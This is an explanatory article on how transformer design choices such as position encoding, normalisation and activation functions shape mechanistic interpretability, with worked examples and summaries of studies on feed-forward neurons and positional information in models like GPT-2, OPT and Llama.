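# How the architecture of transformer language models affects mechanistic interpretability

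## What a feed-forward neuron reads, and how it is studied

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes in terms of the network's parts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Much of the field studies transformer language models, which predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models.

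Transformer language models share a basic design but differ in the details. For example, GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) encode word order in different ways, rescale their internal vectors by different formulas and use different nonlinear functions. Such differences bear on how well an explanation of one model applies to others. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that lessons from small models transfer to large ones if the same internal features and mechanisms recur across models. Otherwise, each model needs its own investigation.

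The effect of architecture is easiest to follow at the feed-forward neuron, which takes in one vector and outputs one number. Elhage and colleagues estimate that feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The vector a neuron receives combines the outputs of earlier parts of the model.

### From text to the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a trained vector for each token, called the token embedding. This vector has 6,144 entries in the open model GPT-NeoX-20B (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022, *GPT-NeoX-20B*).

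The residual stream is a vector that the model keeps at each token position, and it starts as the token embedding. Each layer in turn reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. Because layers only add to the stream, information persists unless a later layer removes it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

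A typical layer has two sublayers. The first, attention, moves information from one position to another. It consists of several heads that work side by side (GPT-NeoX-20B has 64 in each of its 44 layers). A head multiplies the vector at each position by three trained matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kⱼ = W_K xⱼ,  vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

To determine how much position i takes from an earlier position j, the head computes the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ and divides it by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax over all positions up to and including i turns the results into weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O and adds the product to the stream at position i. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions information comes from, while W_V and W_O determine what the head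 copies and how it writes it to the stream.

The second sublayer, the feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. It typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions. Each hidden unit, or neuron, has reading weights w, which pick out a direction in the stream, and output weights u, which set the direction in which it writes. The neuron multiplies u by its activation and adds the result to the stream.

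### The sum behind a neuron's activation

In a plain feed-forward layer a neuron computes

activation = f(w · Norm(x) + b)

Here x is the residual stream at the neuron's position, Norm is a normalisation step that rescales it, b is a trained bias and f is the nonlinearity. The number inside the brackets is the pre-activation. The stream itself is a sum:

x = token embedding + position embedding (if the model has one) + attention outputs + earlier feed-forward outputs

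If we ignore normalisation, the dot product with w distributes over this sum, so the pre-activation splits into separate contributions. One comes from the current token, and each attention head adds another that depends on the tokens it attended to. An earlier neuron with activation a and output weights u contributes a(w · u). Since w · u is fixed, a researcher can calculate the strength of the connection between the two neurons directly from the weights.

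Elhage and colleagues carried out this expansion for a model with a single layer. It gives a table of how strongly each token in the vocabulary excites or inhibits the neuron when it is the current token, plus one table per head for tokens that the head attends to. They compared these tables to the weights of a neuron in an image-recognition network, which are indexed by relative position in the image rather than by attention head. The expansion gets harder with depth because the sum also includes the outputs of earlier neurons, which have already passed through a nonlinearity. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the residual stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

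Architecture changes this picture in four places. First, it determines which terms the sum contains. GPT-2 adds an absolute position embedding, a learned vector for each position, before the first layer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, include such a vector in their general equation but note that modern models typically use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates the queries and keys by an angle proportional to position and adds nothing to the stream. Models that use ALiBi, a penalty on attention scores that grows with distance, and models with no explicit position encoding (NoPE) also add nothing to it, so in all three cases the neuron's input has no position term.

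Architectures also differ in how they rescale the stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm only divides by their root mean square. In both cases the divisor, called the normalisation scale, depends on the whole stream, so the contributions to a pre-activation are not strictly independent. The field's standard introductory equations mostly leave normalisation out, so they vary less with architecture than the models they describe. Elhage and colleagues ignored layer normalisation for clarity, Rai and colleagues omit both it and position embeddings because they say neither affects their discussion, and Zhang and colleagues remark that interpretability studies often abstract normalisation away.

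A neuron's input also depends on the point at which it reads the stream. Most current models are pre-norm, meaning they normalise each sublayer's input but leave the stream itself unnormalised. Post-norm models normalise the stream after adding each sublayer's output. The feed-forward layer usually reads the stream after attention in the same layer has written to it. GPT-NeoX-20B instead runs the two sublayers in parallel on the same stream, so its neurons do not read the attention output from their own layer.

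Finally, the activation function f varies between models. ReLU returns the pre-activation if it is positive and zero otherwise. GELU is a smooth version of ReLU that lets small negative values through. SwiGLU and GeGLU are gated activations, which multiply two separate readings of the input, so the formula above, which has only one w, does not cover them.

### A worked example

As an example, consider a model with a three-dimensional residual stream, no normalisation and no position vector. A ReLU neuron in this model has reading weights w = (1, −1, 2) and bias b = −1. If the token embedding is (2, 1, 0) and the attention outputs sum to (0, 1, 1), the embedding contributes 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 to the pre-activation and the attention outputs contribute 0 − 1 + 2 = 1. Adding the bias gives a pre-activation of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the activation is also 1.

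Now suppose that the model adds a learned absolute position embedding, which is (0.5, 0, 0.5) at position 3 and (−1, 1, 0) at position 40. These vectors contribute 1.5 and −2 to the neuron's pre-activation, which becomes 2.5 at position 3 and −1 at position 40. ReLU turns the −1 into zero, so the neuron is active only at position 3, even though the token, the attention outputs and the neuron's weights are the same at both positions. For this neuron, the position embedding works like a bias that changes with position.

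The example holds the attention outputs fixed, but in a real model with RoPE, changing the distance alters the attention weights. The attention outputs might then shift from (0, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 0.4). Their contribution would fall from 1 to −0.2, and the neuron would again be inactive. So a neuron in a RoPE model can still depend on position, but only through attention.

### How the main families differ

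The table gives the typical member of each family. In multi-head attention, each head has its own keys and values, while in grouped-query attention several heads share them. Sliding-window attention covers only the most recent tokens.

| Family | Position encoding | Normalisation and placement | Activation | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned absolute position embedding | LayerNorm, pre-norm | GELU | Multi-head |
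| OPT | Learned absolute position embedding | LayerNorm, pre-norm (post-norm in the 350M model) | ReLU | Multi-head |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | LayerNorm, pre-norm, plus one after the embedding | GELU | Multi-head |
| GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia | RoPE on 25% of dimensions | LayerNorm, pre-norm, parallel sublayers | GELU | Multi-head |
| Llama 3 | RoPE | RMSNorm, pre-norm | SwiGLU | Grouped-query |
| Gemma 2 | RoPE | RMSNorm on the input and the output of each sublayer | GeGLU | Grouped-query, alternating sliding-window and full |
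| Qwen 3 (dense models) | RoPE | RMSNorm, pre-norm, also on queries and keys | SwiGLU | Grouped-query |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | RoPE on some dimensions | RMSNorm, pre-norm in its predecessor DeepSeek-V3 | SwiGLU in DeepSeek-V3 | Two compressed types, alternating |

A particular size or version of a model can differ from the rest of its family, as the smaller OPT model does, so the configuration file of the exact model under study is more reliable than the table. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report for the newest model in the table, does not list normalisation or the activation function among the main changes, and it keeps DeepSeek-V3's settings wherever it specifies no others.

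DeepSeek-V4 replaces the ordinary residual connection with what its developers call manifold-constrained hyper-connections. Sebastian Raschka explains that these replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, four in this case, with learned mappings between them. The model card from DeepSeek (2026) adds that the mappings are doubly stochastic matrices, whose entries are non-negative and whose rows and columns each sum to one. The mappings blend an early component's output across streams before it reaches a later neuron, so the simple sum given above no longer describes the neuron's input exactly. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* describes the model's two alternating kinds of attention, both of which compress the stored keys and values to save memory on long texts.

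### Why single neurons are plausible units

The individual coordinates of the residual stream are a poor choice of units for analysing a model, because nothing in the architecture distinguishes one from another. One could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and get entirely different coordinates without changing the model's behaviour (normalisation aside).

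Rotating neurons' activations before the nonlinearity and rotating them back afterwards can change the result, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns the pre-activations (1, −1) of two neurons into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The neuron axes are therefore special in a way that the axes of the residual stream are not. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis and argues that it encourages the model to align its features, the properties of the input that it represents, with single neurons. The distinction is one of degree, because computer arithmetic and the common training algorithm Adam slightly favour the standard axes everywhere, as Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer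 & Glossary* notes.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition: a model can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions, which causes some interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were often present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two opposed pairs, and at 90 per cent it arranged all five as a pentagon. They were cautious about how far these results apply to real models, but superposition fitted what researchers had seen in them. A year earlier, the *Mathematical Framework* had reported little success in understanding neurons in language models, apart from some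 in early layers that responded to clusters of short phrases.

More recent results give more support to neurons as units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, sets of components that together carry out a task, in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main test was subject-verb agreement, such as scoring "are" above "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by estimated importance, kept the top ones, fixed the rest at their average activation and measured how much of the score difference remained. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the difference, and disabling them removed nearly all of it. The circuits were about 100 times larger when they used the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output instead of neuron activations. The privileged-basis argument would predict this gap because, although both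 describe the same layer, only the activations come directly from an elementwise nonlinearity.

Finding a small circuit for agreement does not show that each of its neurons has one meaning, because the test sentences follow a few templates. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the features of transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate a feed-forward layer with units meant to be easier to interpret. Neurons were about as coherent as transcoder features on the inputs that activated them most, but clearly less coherent over their whole range of activation. Neurons also failed to pick out specific two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the right phrase 75.6 per cent of the time, while for neurons in ordinary models this almost never happened. These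 are all gated models, and Shabalin and Piotrowski had to split each neuron in two by the sign of its activation before comparing it with transcoder features. A single neuron is thus a reasonable unit to study when it fires strongly, but a doubtful one when it fires weakly.

### Four methods

Direct logit attribution estimates a component's direct effect on the output scores by projecting its output onto the vocabulary. For a neuron with activation a and output weights u, this means multiplying au by the unembedding matrix, which gives one number for each possible next token. The estimate leaves out any effect that passes through later layers, and it requires an assumption about the final normalisation. The logit lens is a related method that applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. Rai and colleagues also describe its use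 on the outputs of single sublayers.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another prompt and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of taking activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" and inserting them into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", the patched activations carry information about the landmark.

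An unchanged output after a patch does not always mean that the relevant information is elsewhere, although *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, treats it as a sign of this. The result also depends on the direction of the patch, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an invented circuit. In it, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that reads both words from the stream raises the score of "Prize". If one starts from a run on random words and restores only the head's output, nothing changes because the neuron still lacks "Peace", even though the head is essential to the circuit. Putting corrupted activations into the intact run instead identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. But where two components can each do the job alone, restoring activations finds what corrupting them one at a time would miss.

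Attribution patching is a gradient-based approximation to activation patching. It multiplies the difference between the two values of an activation by the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation, so one backward pass gives estimates for every component. The approximation assumes that the model responds linearly between the two values. In the worked example, the neuron at position 40 has a pre-activation of −1. An attention output that contributed 3 more would raise this to 2 and switch the neuron on, but attribution patching would predict no change through that neuron because the gradient of ReLU at −1 is zero.

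Fixes for this problem depend on the architecture. Integrated gradients, a slower method, averages the gradient over several steps between the two values. Arora and colleagues got smaller circuits with RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP treats the attention weights, the RMSNorm scale and the part of the SiLU function (the nonlinearity inside SwiGLU) that multiplies its input as constants. It also halves the gradient wherever two signals multiply each other. These rules fit the operations in Llama 3 and would have to change for a model with different operations.

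A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reproduce a model's activations from a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It computes the feature values as g(W(x − c) + d), where x is the activation vector, W is a trained matrix, c and d are trained biases, and g is a nonlinearity, traditionally ReLU. A second matrix then reconstructs x from these values. The method is meant to separate features that share neurons, but the reconstruction is imperfect, so the features don't fully account for the activations.

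Transcoders use a similar design to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. A transcoder can approximate that output well without preserving the layer's effect on the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced feed-forward layers either with transcoders or with only their most active neurons, followed by a small trained correction. The transcoders reproduced the layer's output more accurately, but the neurons kept the model's predictions closer to the original.

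## Where positional information enters, and which neurons respond to it

Attention compares and averages token vectors without regard to their order, and a feed-forward layer processes each position separately, so a transformer needs another source of information about word order. Designers can add a position vector to the residual stream before the first layer or modify the attention scores inside each layer. Some models do neither and rely on the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.

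### In the stream or in the attention scores

A learned absolute position embedding pᵢ enters the residual stream before the first layer, so every later head and neuron can read it unless an earlier layer has cancelled it. Ignoring normalisation, its direct effect on the pre-activation of a neuron with input weights w is w · pᵢ, which a researcher can calculate for every position from the weights alone.

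RoPE acts on queries and keys instead. It multiplies the query at position i by a rotation R(i) and the key at position j by R(j), so their dot product becomes

(R(i)qᵢ) · (R(j)kⱼ) = qᵢ · R(j − i)kⱼ

RoPE's rotation affects the attention score only through the distance between the query and key positions. The rotation complicates the analysis of attention heads, but it is not applied to the residual stream. ALiBi also uses distance, subtracting s(i − j) from the score between a query at position i and a key at position j, where s is a fixed slope for each head. A NoPE model computes the scores from the queries and keys without positional adjustment.

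### The positional part of the stream

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured how much of the stream depends on position. Their method works for any position encoding. They ran several thousand texts through a model, collected the vector h at each position t of each text c after a given layer, and split it into four parts:

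h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the average over all texts and positions. The position part pos(t) is the average over all texts at position t, minus μ, and the context part ctx(c) is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ. The remainder includes information about the particular token.

For example, suppose one coordinate of the stream takes the values 1 and 5 at the two positions of text A, and 3 and 9 at those of text B. The overall mean is 4.5, the position parts are −2.5 and 2.5, and the context parts are −1.5 for A and 1.5 for B. Adding these up gives 0.5 and 5.5 for A and 3.5 and 8.5 for B. The remainders are 0.5 or −0.5 because the value rises more from the first position to the second in text B than in text A.

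The position part is broader than the position embedding, because it includes anything that layers compute from position. It could also reflect regularities in the texts, such as titles at the start. But Song and Zhong found a similar positional pattern when they fed random tokens to BLOOM, so text regularities can't explain all of it.

They measured its size by dividing the operator norm of the position parts by the operator norm of all the stream vectors after subtracting μ. The operator norm measures how large a set of vectors is along its strongest direction, so a ratio of 0.84 doesn't mean that position accounts for 84 per cent of the stream. The table gives the results on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. BERT is a Google model from 2018 that fills in masked words and has no causal mask.

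| Model | Parameters | Position encoding | Average over layers | Before the first layer | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | Learned absolute | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BERT | 124M | Learned absolute | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| BLOOM | 560M | ALiBi | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 | 7B | RoPE | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The two models with position embeddings have much larger averages, but the four models also differ in size, training data, normalisation and activation function, and BERT has a different training task. The ranking therefore doesn't isolate the effect of position encoding. The averages also depend on the text used. Llama 2 averaged 0.07 on Wikipedia articles and 0.21 on code.

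The values before the first layer are easier to interpret. In BLOOM and Llama 2 they are close to zero, as expected for models that add no position vector, and they rise after one layer. In Llama 2 the ratio rises from 0.04 to 0.15. By one estimate, the position part in Llama 2 is spread over about 52 directions before the first layer, as chance differences between tokens might be, and lies almost entirely along one direction after it. These changes are consistent with attention supplying the positional information.

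GPT-2 shows the opposite pattern. Its ratio stays above 0.97 for the first eight layers and falls to 0.08 after the last. The original position embedding cannot by itself explain why the ratio stays high for so long, because on random tokens the average length of the stream vector grew about elevenfold in the first layer and 110-fold by the end. The vectors after the first layer were also nearly orthogonal to those before it. Earlier layers must therefore have recomputed much of the positional signal that reaches a middle-layer neuron.

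In all four models, the position parts occupied only about 9 to 13 dimensions and traced a smooth curve, often a spiral, as the position increased. Song and Zhong report that the position and context parts are nearly orthogonal, which would let a neuron respond to one without interference from the other. The evidence for this is strongest in GPT-2 and BERT, where the average cosine similarity between the two parts was about 0.05, compared with roughly 0.1 for random vectors. The average was 0.16 for BLOOM and 0.19 for Llama 2.

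Song and Zhong left out the first token of every text because it draws a large share of attention and distorts the measurements. This omission affects RoPE models in particular, because in some of them the first position's vector differs most from all the others.

### Positional neurons in OPT

A large positional component in the stream doesn't show that individual neurons respond to it. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to position in Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT has learned absolute position embeddings and ReLU neurons, which output exactly zero unless they fire. Voita and colleagues recorded only whether each neuron fired. They ran even the largest model on a single GPU by loading one layer at a time.

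While counting dead neurons, which never fire, they noticed others that fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. They then took full-length texts of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, a set of mathematics problems and a collection of computer code. For every neuron they computed the mutual information between position and firing, which measures how much the position tells an observer about whether the neuron fires:

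I = (1/T) Σₚ [ fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f)) ]

Here T is the length of the text, fₚ is how often the neuron fires at position p, and f is how often it fires overall. They classed a neuron as positional if I > 0.05.

A neuron that fires equally often everywhere scores zero. One that always fires in the first half of a text and never in the second scores log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The threshold is far below this, so a neuron that fires 66 per cent of the time in the first half and 34 per cent in the second would score 0.052 and pass, although position only changes how likely it is to fire. But a neuron that fires at all of the first ten positions and nowhere else, the kind that prompted the test, would score about 0.03 and fail because it fires at so few positions.

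Voita and colleagues sorted the neurons that passed into four types by how firing frequency varied with position.

| Type | Firing pattern | Change with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | Fires in some position ranges and falls silent between them | Most common type below 6.7B parameters, absent in larger models |
| Both extremes | Always fires in one range and never in another, usually before or after some position | Fewer from 13B to 66B |
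| One extreme | Always fires in some range, or never does, but not both | More common from 13B to 66B |
| Other | Frequency varies with position but never stays at 0 or 1 | No clear trend given |

They also distinguished strong from weak oscillatory neurons. A strong one responds to position alone. Within each relevant range of positions, it activates either always or never, and the pattern is the same for prose, mathematics and code.

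The clearest case is the second layer of the 125M model, which has ten strong oscillatory neurons. Their position ranges have nearly the same shape but are shifted. Together they cover all 2,048 positions, and none is redundant. The combination of neurons that fire therefore narrows down the position much further than any single neuron could.

The smooth curves that Song and Zhong found could explain how oscillatory neurons arise. If a neuron reads a spiral along one direction, its pre-activation rises and falls as the position increases, and ReLU turns this wave into alternating ranges of positions where the neuron is active or inactive. This is only a guess for OPT, because Song and Zhong did not study OPT and Voita and colleagues did not trace the neurons back to their inputs.

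Every OPT model has learned absolute position embeddings, so the type of position embedding doesn't explain the change with size. Voita and colleagues interpret the change as larger models relying less on exact position. The amount of training also matters. In a 125M model they trained themselves, they found strong positional neurons after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches, but oscillatory ones only after 300,000. Positional neurons also appear in the 350M model, the only post-norm model in the family, which differs from the rest in several other ways too.

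Within each model, the number of positional neurons rises and falls twice, once in roughly the first third of the layers and again in the rest. Voita and colleagues suggest that the early ones help the model detect short local patterns and the later ones help it use longer contexts, but they did not test this.

Their most informative comparison for architecture is between two 125M models trained the same way on 3 billion tokens of web text, one with position embeddings and one without (NoPE). The NoPE model also developed many strong positional neurons. The main difference was that none of them were oscillatory; they followed broader patterns, such as firing only before or after a certain position. Positional neurons can therefore form without position embeddings, but the embeddings seem to help a model locate a token precisely. The comparison covers only one small model size, and the training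 set was about 60 times smaller than OPT's.

### Neurons that do not fit the key-value view

These neurons are hard to reconcile with the popular account of feed-forward layers as key-value memories, which Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021. On this account, a neuron's input weights are a key that matches patterns in the text, and its output weights are a value that makes certain next tokens more likely. Voita and colleagues also found many neurons that fit this account, including detectors for particular tokens.

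A strong positional neuron conflicts with both halves of the key-value account. It fires at the same positions in any text, so no textual pattern serves as its key, and its output weights do not seem to correspond to a meaningful set of next tokens. The evidence for the first point is much stronger, because Voita and colleagues measured firing across several kinds of text but report no comparable measurement for the output weights. Their result shows that the key-value account applies only to some neurons, but not what later layers do with the output of the positional ones.

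A researcher who labels neurons by the texts that activate them most could easily mistake a positional neuron for a polysemantic one, because its top examples would have nothing in common except their position. Plotting the neuron's firing frequency against position would reveal the pattern. Direct logit attribution is also uninformative if the neuron mainly passes positional information to later layers, since the method leaves out effects that act through those layers.

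### How position returns without a position vector

The NoPE model in this comparison has no positional encodings, so it must have obtained its positional information another way. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, had already shown that such models work almost as well as models with positional encodings. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on part of the Pile, a large English text collection, and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The NoPE model scored 13.10, against 13.05 with learned absolute embeddings and 12.51 with ALiBi.

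They then trained probes, small separate networks that take a token's vector after each layer and predict the token's position (0 to 1,023). In the NoPE model, the probe did no better than chance after the first layer. Accuracy improved within four layers, and by the middle of the network the probes were about as accurate as in the model with learned embeddings. The NoPE probes worked best near the start of a text and became less precise further on. In every model, the probes lost accuracy in the final layers, which matches the late decline of the positional part in GPT-2.

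A probe shows that information is present in a vector but not that the model uses it. Haviv and colleagues therefore shuffled the tokens before a chosen token and measured the model's loss on that token. The loss rose from about 4 to about 11. This confirms that the NoPE model depends on word order, but shuffling would also raise the loss of a model that tracked only the relative order of words.

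Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the model can infer position from the number of tokens it can attend to, which the causal mask increases by one at each step. To test this, they trained models that fill in masked words and have no causal mask. Perplexity was 4.06 with learned position embeddings and 147.18 without any position encoding.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* that if a first-layer head gives all earlier tokens equal weight, its average output over many texts is the same at every position. The average changes with position only if the head gives some tokens more weight than others, so being able to attend to more tokens is not enough to produce a positional signal.

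A simple case illustrates their argument. Suppose that tokens have value 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that a head attends only to tokens with value 1 whenever one is available. At the first position only one token is available, so the head's average output is 0. At the second position a 1 is available in three cases out of four, so the average is 0.5. At position i the average is 1 − 2^(1−i), which is 0.75 at the third position and 0.998 at the tenth. The average therefore differs clearly among the first few positions but hardly at all among later ones.

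Dong and colleagues observed this pattern in trained models. They further trained several versions of TinyLlama, a small model built like Llama, on 50 billion tokens, with RoPE, ALiBi or no position encoding. They then averaged the stream vectors at each position over 32,000 texts and called the averages positional vectors. Each corresponds to μ + pos(t) in Song and Zhong's decomposition. After the first layer, only roughly the first four positions had clearly distinct vectors. By the seventh layer, the vectors differed across the whole text.

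One experiment tested whether later positions obtain their vectors from the first ones by removing the positional part of tokens 1 to 4 inside the attention layers. In the NoPE model, the positional vectors beyond token 256 then no longer resembled the originals (cosine similarity −0.18), and perplexity rose from 7.56 to over 1,000. Doing the same to tokens 4 to 256 left the similarity at 0.90 and perplexity at 10.23. Removing the content-related part of the first tokens also had little effect.

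The RoPE version gave comparable results, with a similarity of 0.17 and a perplexity above 1,000. But when Dong and colleagues also removed the average vector μ from the first tokens, the damage was smaller, with a similarity of 0.85 and a perplexity of 12.28. The collapse in the narrower test may therefore come partly from leaving μ by itself at the first tokens, where the model never encounters it, rather than from the loss of positional information.

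Versions with windowed attention, where a token can attend only to the previous 512 tokens, give more direct evidence that positional information spreads from the start of the text. After the first layer, only the first tokens had distinct positional vectors. Each further layer extended this region by about 512 positions, which is as far as one layer can carry information.

All the main versions came from the same RoPE checkpoint, so the NoPE version could have inherited behavior from it. To address this, Dong and colleagues trained another NoPE model from scratch and also tested Llama 3 8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B. In all four models, the first layer separated only the initial tokens. Removing the positional part of those tokens raised perplexity to 217 in Qwen and above 1,000 in the others.

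### Absolute position in RoPE models

RoPE's formula uses only the distances between tokens, but attention in RoPE models also depends on absolute position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traces this dependence to the causal mask and the residual stream.

The effect of the mask follows from the softmax. Suppose that a head's scores depend only on distance, so that the score between positions i and j is g(i − j). If positions start at 0, the attention weight is

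aᵢⱼ = exp(g(i − j)) / Zᵢ,  where Zᵢ = exp(g(0)) + exp(g(1)) + … + exp(g(i))

The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator, Zᵢ, gains a term with every position. If all scores are equal, the weight on the previous token is 1/2 at position 1 and 1/100 at position 99. If exp(g) halves with each step of distance, Zᵢ is 1 at position 0, 1.5 at position 1 and 1.94 at position 4, and it never exceeds 2. A head that favours nearby tokens this strongly can therefore use Zᵢ to distinguish only the first few positions.

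The residual stream is a source of positional information because attention heads compute their queries and keys from it. Once earlier layers have written something that varies with position into the stream, later heads can read it, and RoPE's rotation does not fully obscure it.

Ruscio and colleagues measured what they call leakage, the extent to which attention depends on absolute position. For each head, they predicted the attention scores using a separate free parameter for every distance. They then added the positions i and j as predictors and recorded the increase in R², the share of variation explained. If the scores depended only on distance, the increase would be zero. Because the distance parameters already account for i − j, including i and j adds only a single linear trend. The measure would therefore miss much of a dependence that oscillates with position, like that of the neurons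 in small OPT models.

In 256-token Wikipedia passages run through Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Mistral 7B, leakage averaged over heads was small, between 0.014 and 0.018. It was much higher at the start of the text, at 0.25 to 0.31 for positions 0 to 4, then fell to about 0.03 at positions 12 to 24 and below 0.02 after that. This matters for interpretability research because many experiments use prompts of fewer than 25 tokens. Shifting a short sentence by a few positions may change the attention pattern even in a RoPE model.

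To separate the two sources, Ruscio and colleagues removed the causal mask from the trained models and measured leakage again. They attributed the remaining leakage to the stream and the reduction to the mask. Overall leakage fell to 35 per cent of its original value in Llama, 9 per cent in Qwen and 12 per cent in Mistral. Switching off RoPE's rotation increased leakage two- to threefold, which they take as evidence that the rotation normally obscures positional information in the stream.

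The share that they attribute to the mask depends strongly on how one averages.

| Model | Mask's share, all positions | Mask's share, positions 0 to 4 | Mask's share, average of layer-by-layer figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 62% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 91% | 80% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 49% | 34% |

The first and last columns are inconsistent. A figure pooled over all layers should lie between the lowest and highest figures for single layers, but the stream's share in Llama is between 50 and 70 per cent in every layer and about 36 per cent when pooled. Ruscio and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They conclude that Qwen's modified rotation speeds suppress the stream's contribution and that Mistral's sliding-window attention lets it build up with depth. Qwen has the largest mask share in every column, but the order of Llama and Mistral changes between columns,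 and the three models differ in other ways.

The split also depends on the assumption that the two sources add up. Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge that removing the mask changes activations throughout a model trained with it, and treat the sum as approximate. At positions 5 to 11 in Llama and Mistral, leakage was slightly higher without the mask. This would give the mask a negative share, but they consider the difference within the margin of error.

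The measurement has two further problems. First, without a mask, every token attends to the same number of others, but a token near the start still has few neighbours on its left. If exp(g) halves with each step in both directions, the denominator is 2 at the first position of a long text and 3 in the middle. Some of the leakage assigned to the stream may come from this edge effect. Second, the leakage formula uses scores from before the softmax, whereas the denominator acts within it. The mask can affect those scores only through what earlier layers have written to the stream, so the percentages overstate how separate the two sources are.

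The account of the stream's contribution has firmer support. Position 0 can attend only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends only on its own token. Llama and Mistral place the same BOS token there in every text. Ruscio and colleagues found exactly the same vector there across eight prompts, about 14 times as long as a typical vector later in the text. Heads throughout the model can read this fixed vector, which is related to attention sinks. Replacing the BOS embedding with that of a random token removed 40 per cent of the leakage left at positions 0 to 4 in the unmasked Llama. Ruscio and colleagues did not identify the source of the other 60 per cent.

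Feed-forward neurons in a RoPE model could also respond to position through a fixed vector at the start of the text. If a head gives position 0 less weight as the text gets longer, its output contains less of that vector, and a neuron that responds to the vector's direction could fire only before a certain point. Such a neuron would resemble the broad positional neurons in the NoPE model of Voita and colleagues, but this is still a hypothesis. Ruscio and colleagues measured attention heads, Song and Zhong averaged whole vectors, as did Dong and colleagues, and none of them counted positional neurons in a RoPE model. The test used on OPT would also need changing, because most RoPE models have gated activations, which are rarely exactly zero.

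### RoPE without a causal mask

Encoders read a whole text in both directions and have no causal mask, so they can be used to check the mask's role. In *Give it Space!*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained small six-layer encoders on about 22 billion tokens to fill in masked words. Three of the encoders differed only in position encoding. One had RoPE, one had learned absolute embeddings, and one had a relative bias, a trained number that depends on the distance between two tokens and is added to their attention score. The team then fitted linear probes to predict each token's position in 512-token documents. The table gives the probes' R², where 1 means perfect prediction.

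| Position encoding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Relative bias | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Learned absolute | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The RoPE encoder retains little absolute position information at any layer, which is consistent with the view that causal RoPE models get much of this information from the attention mask. Its values are above zero, perhaps because tokens near either end of a document have neighbours on only one side. The relative-bias encoder reaches 0.50, so models with distance-based encodings differ in how much absolute position information they retain.

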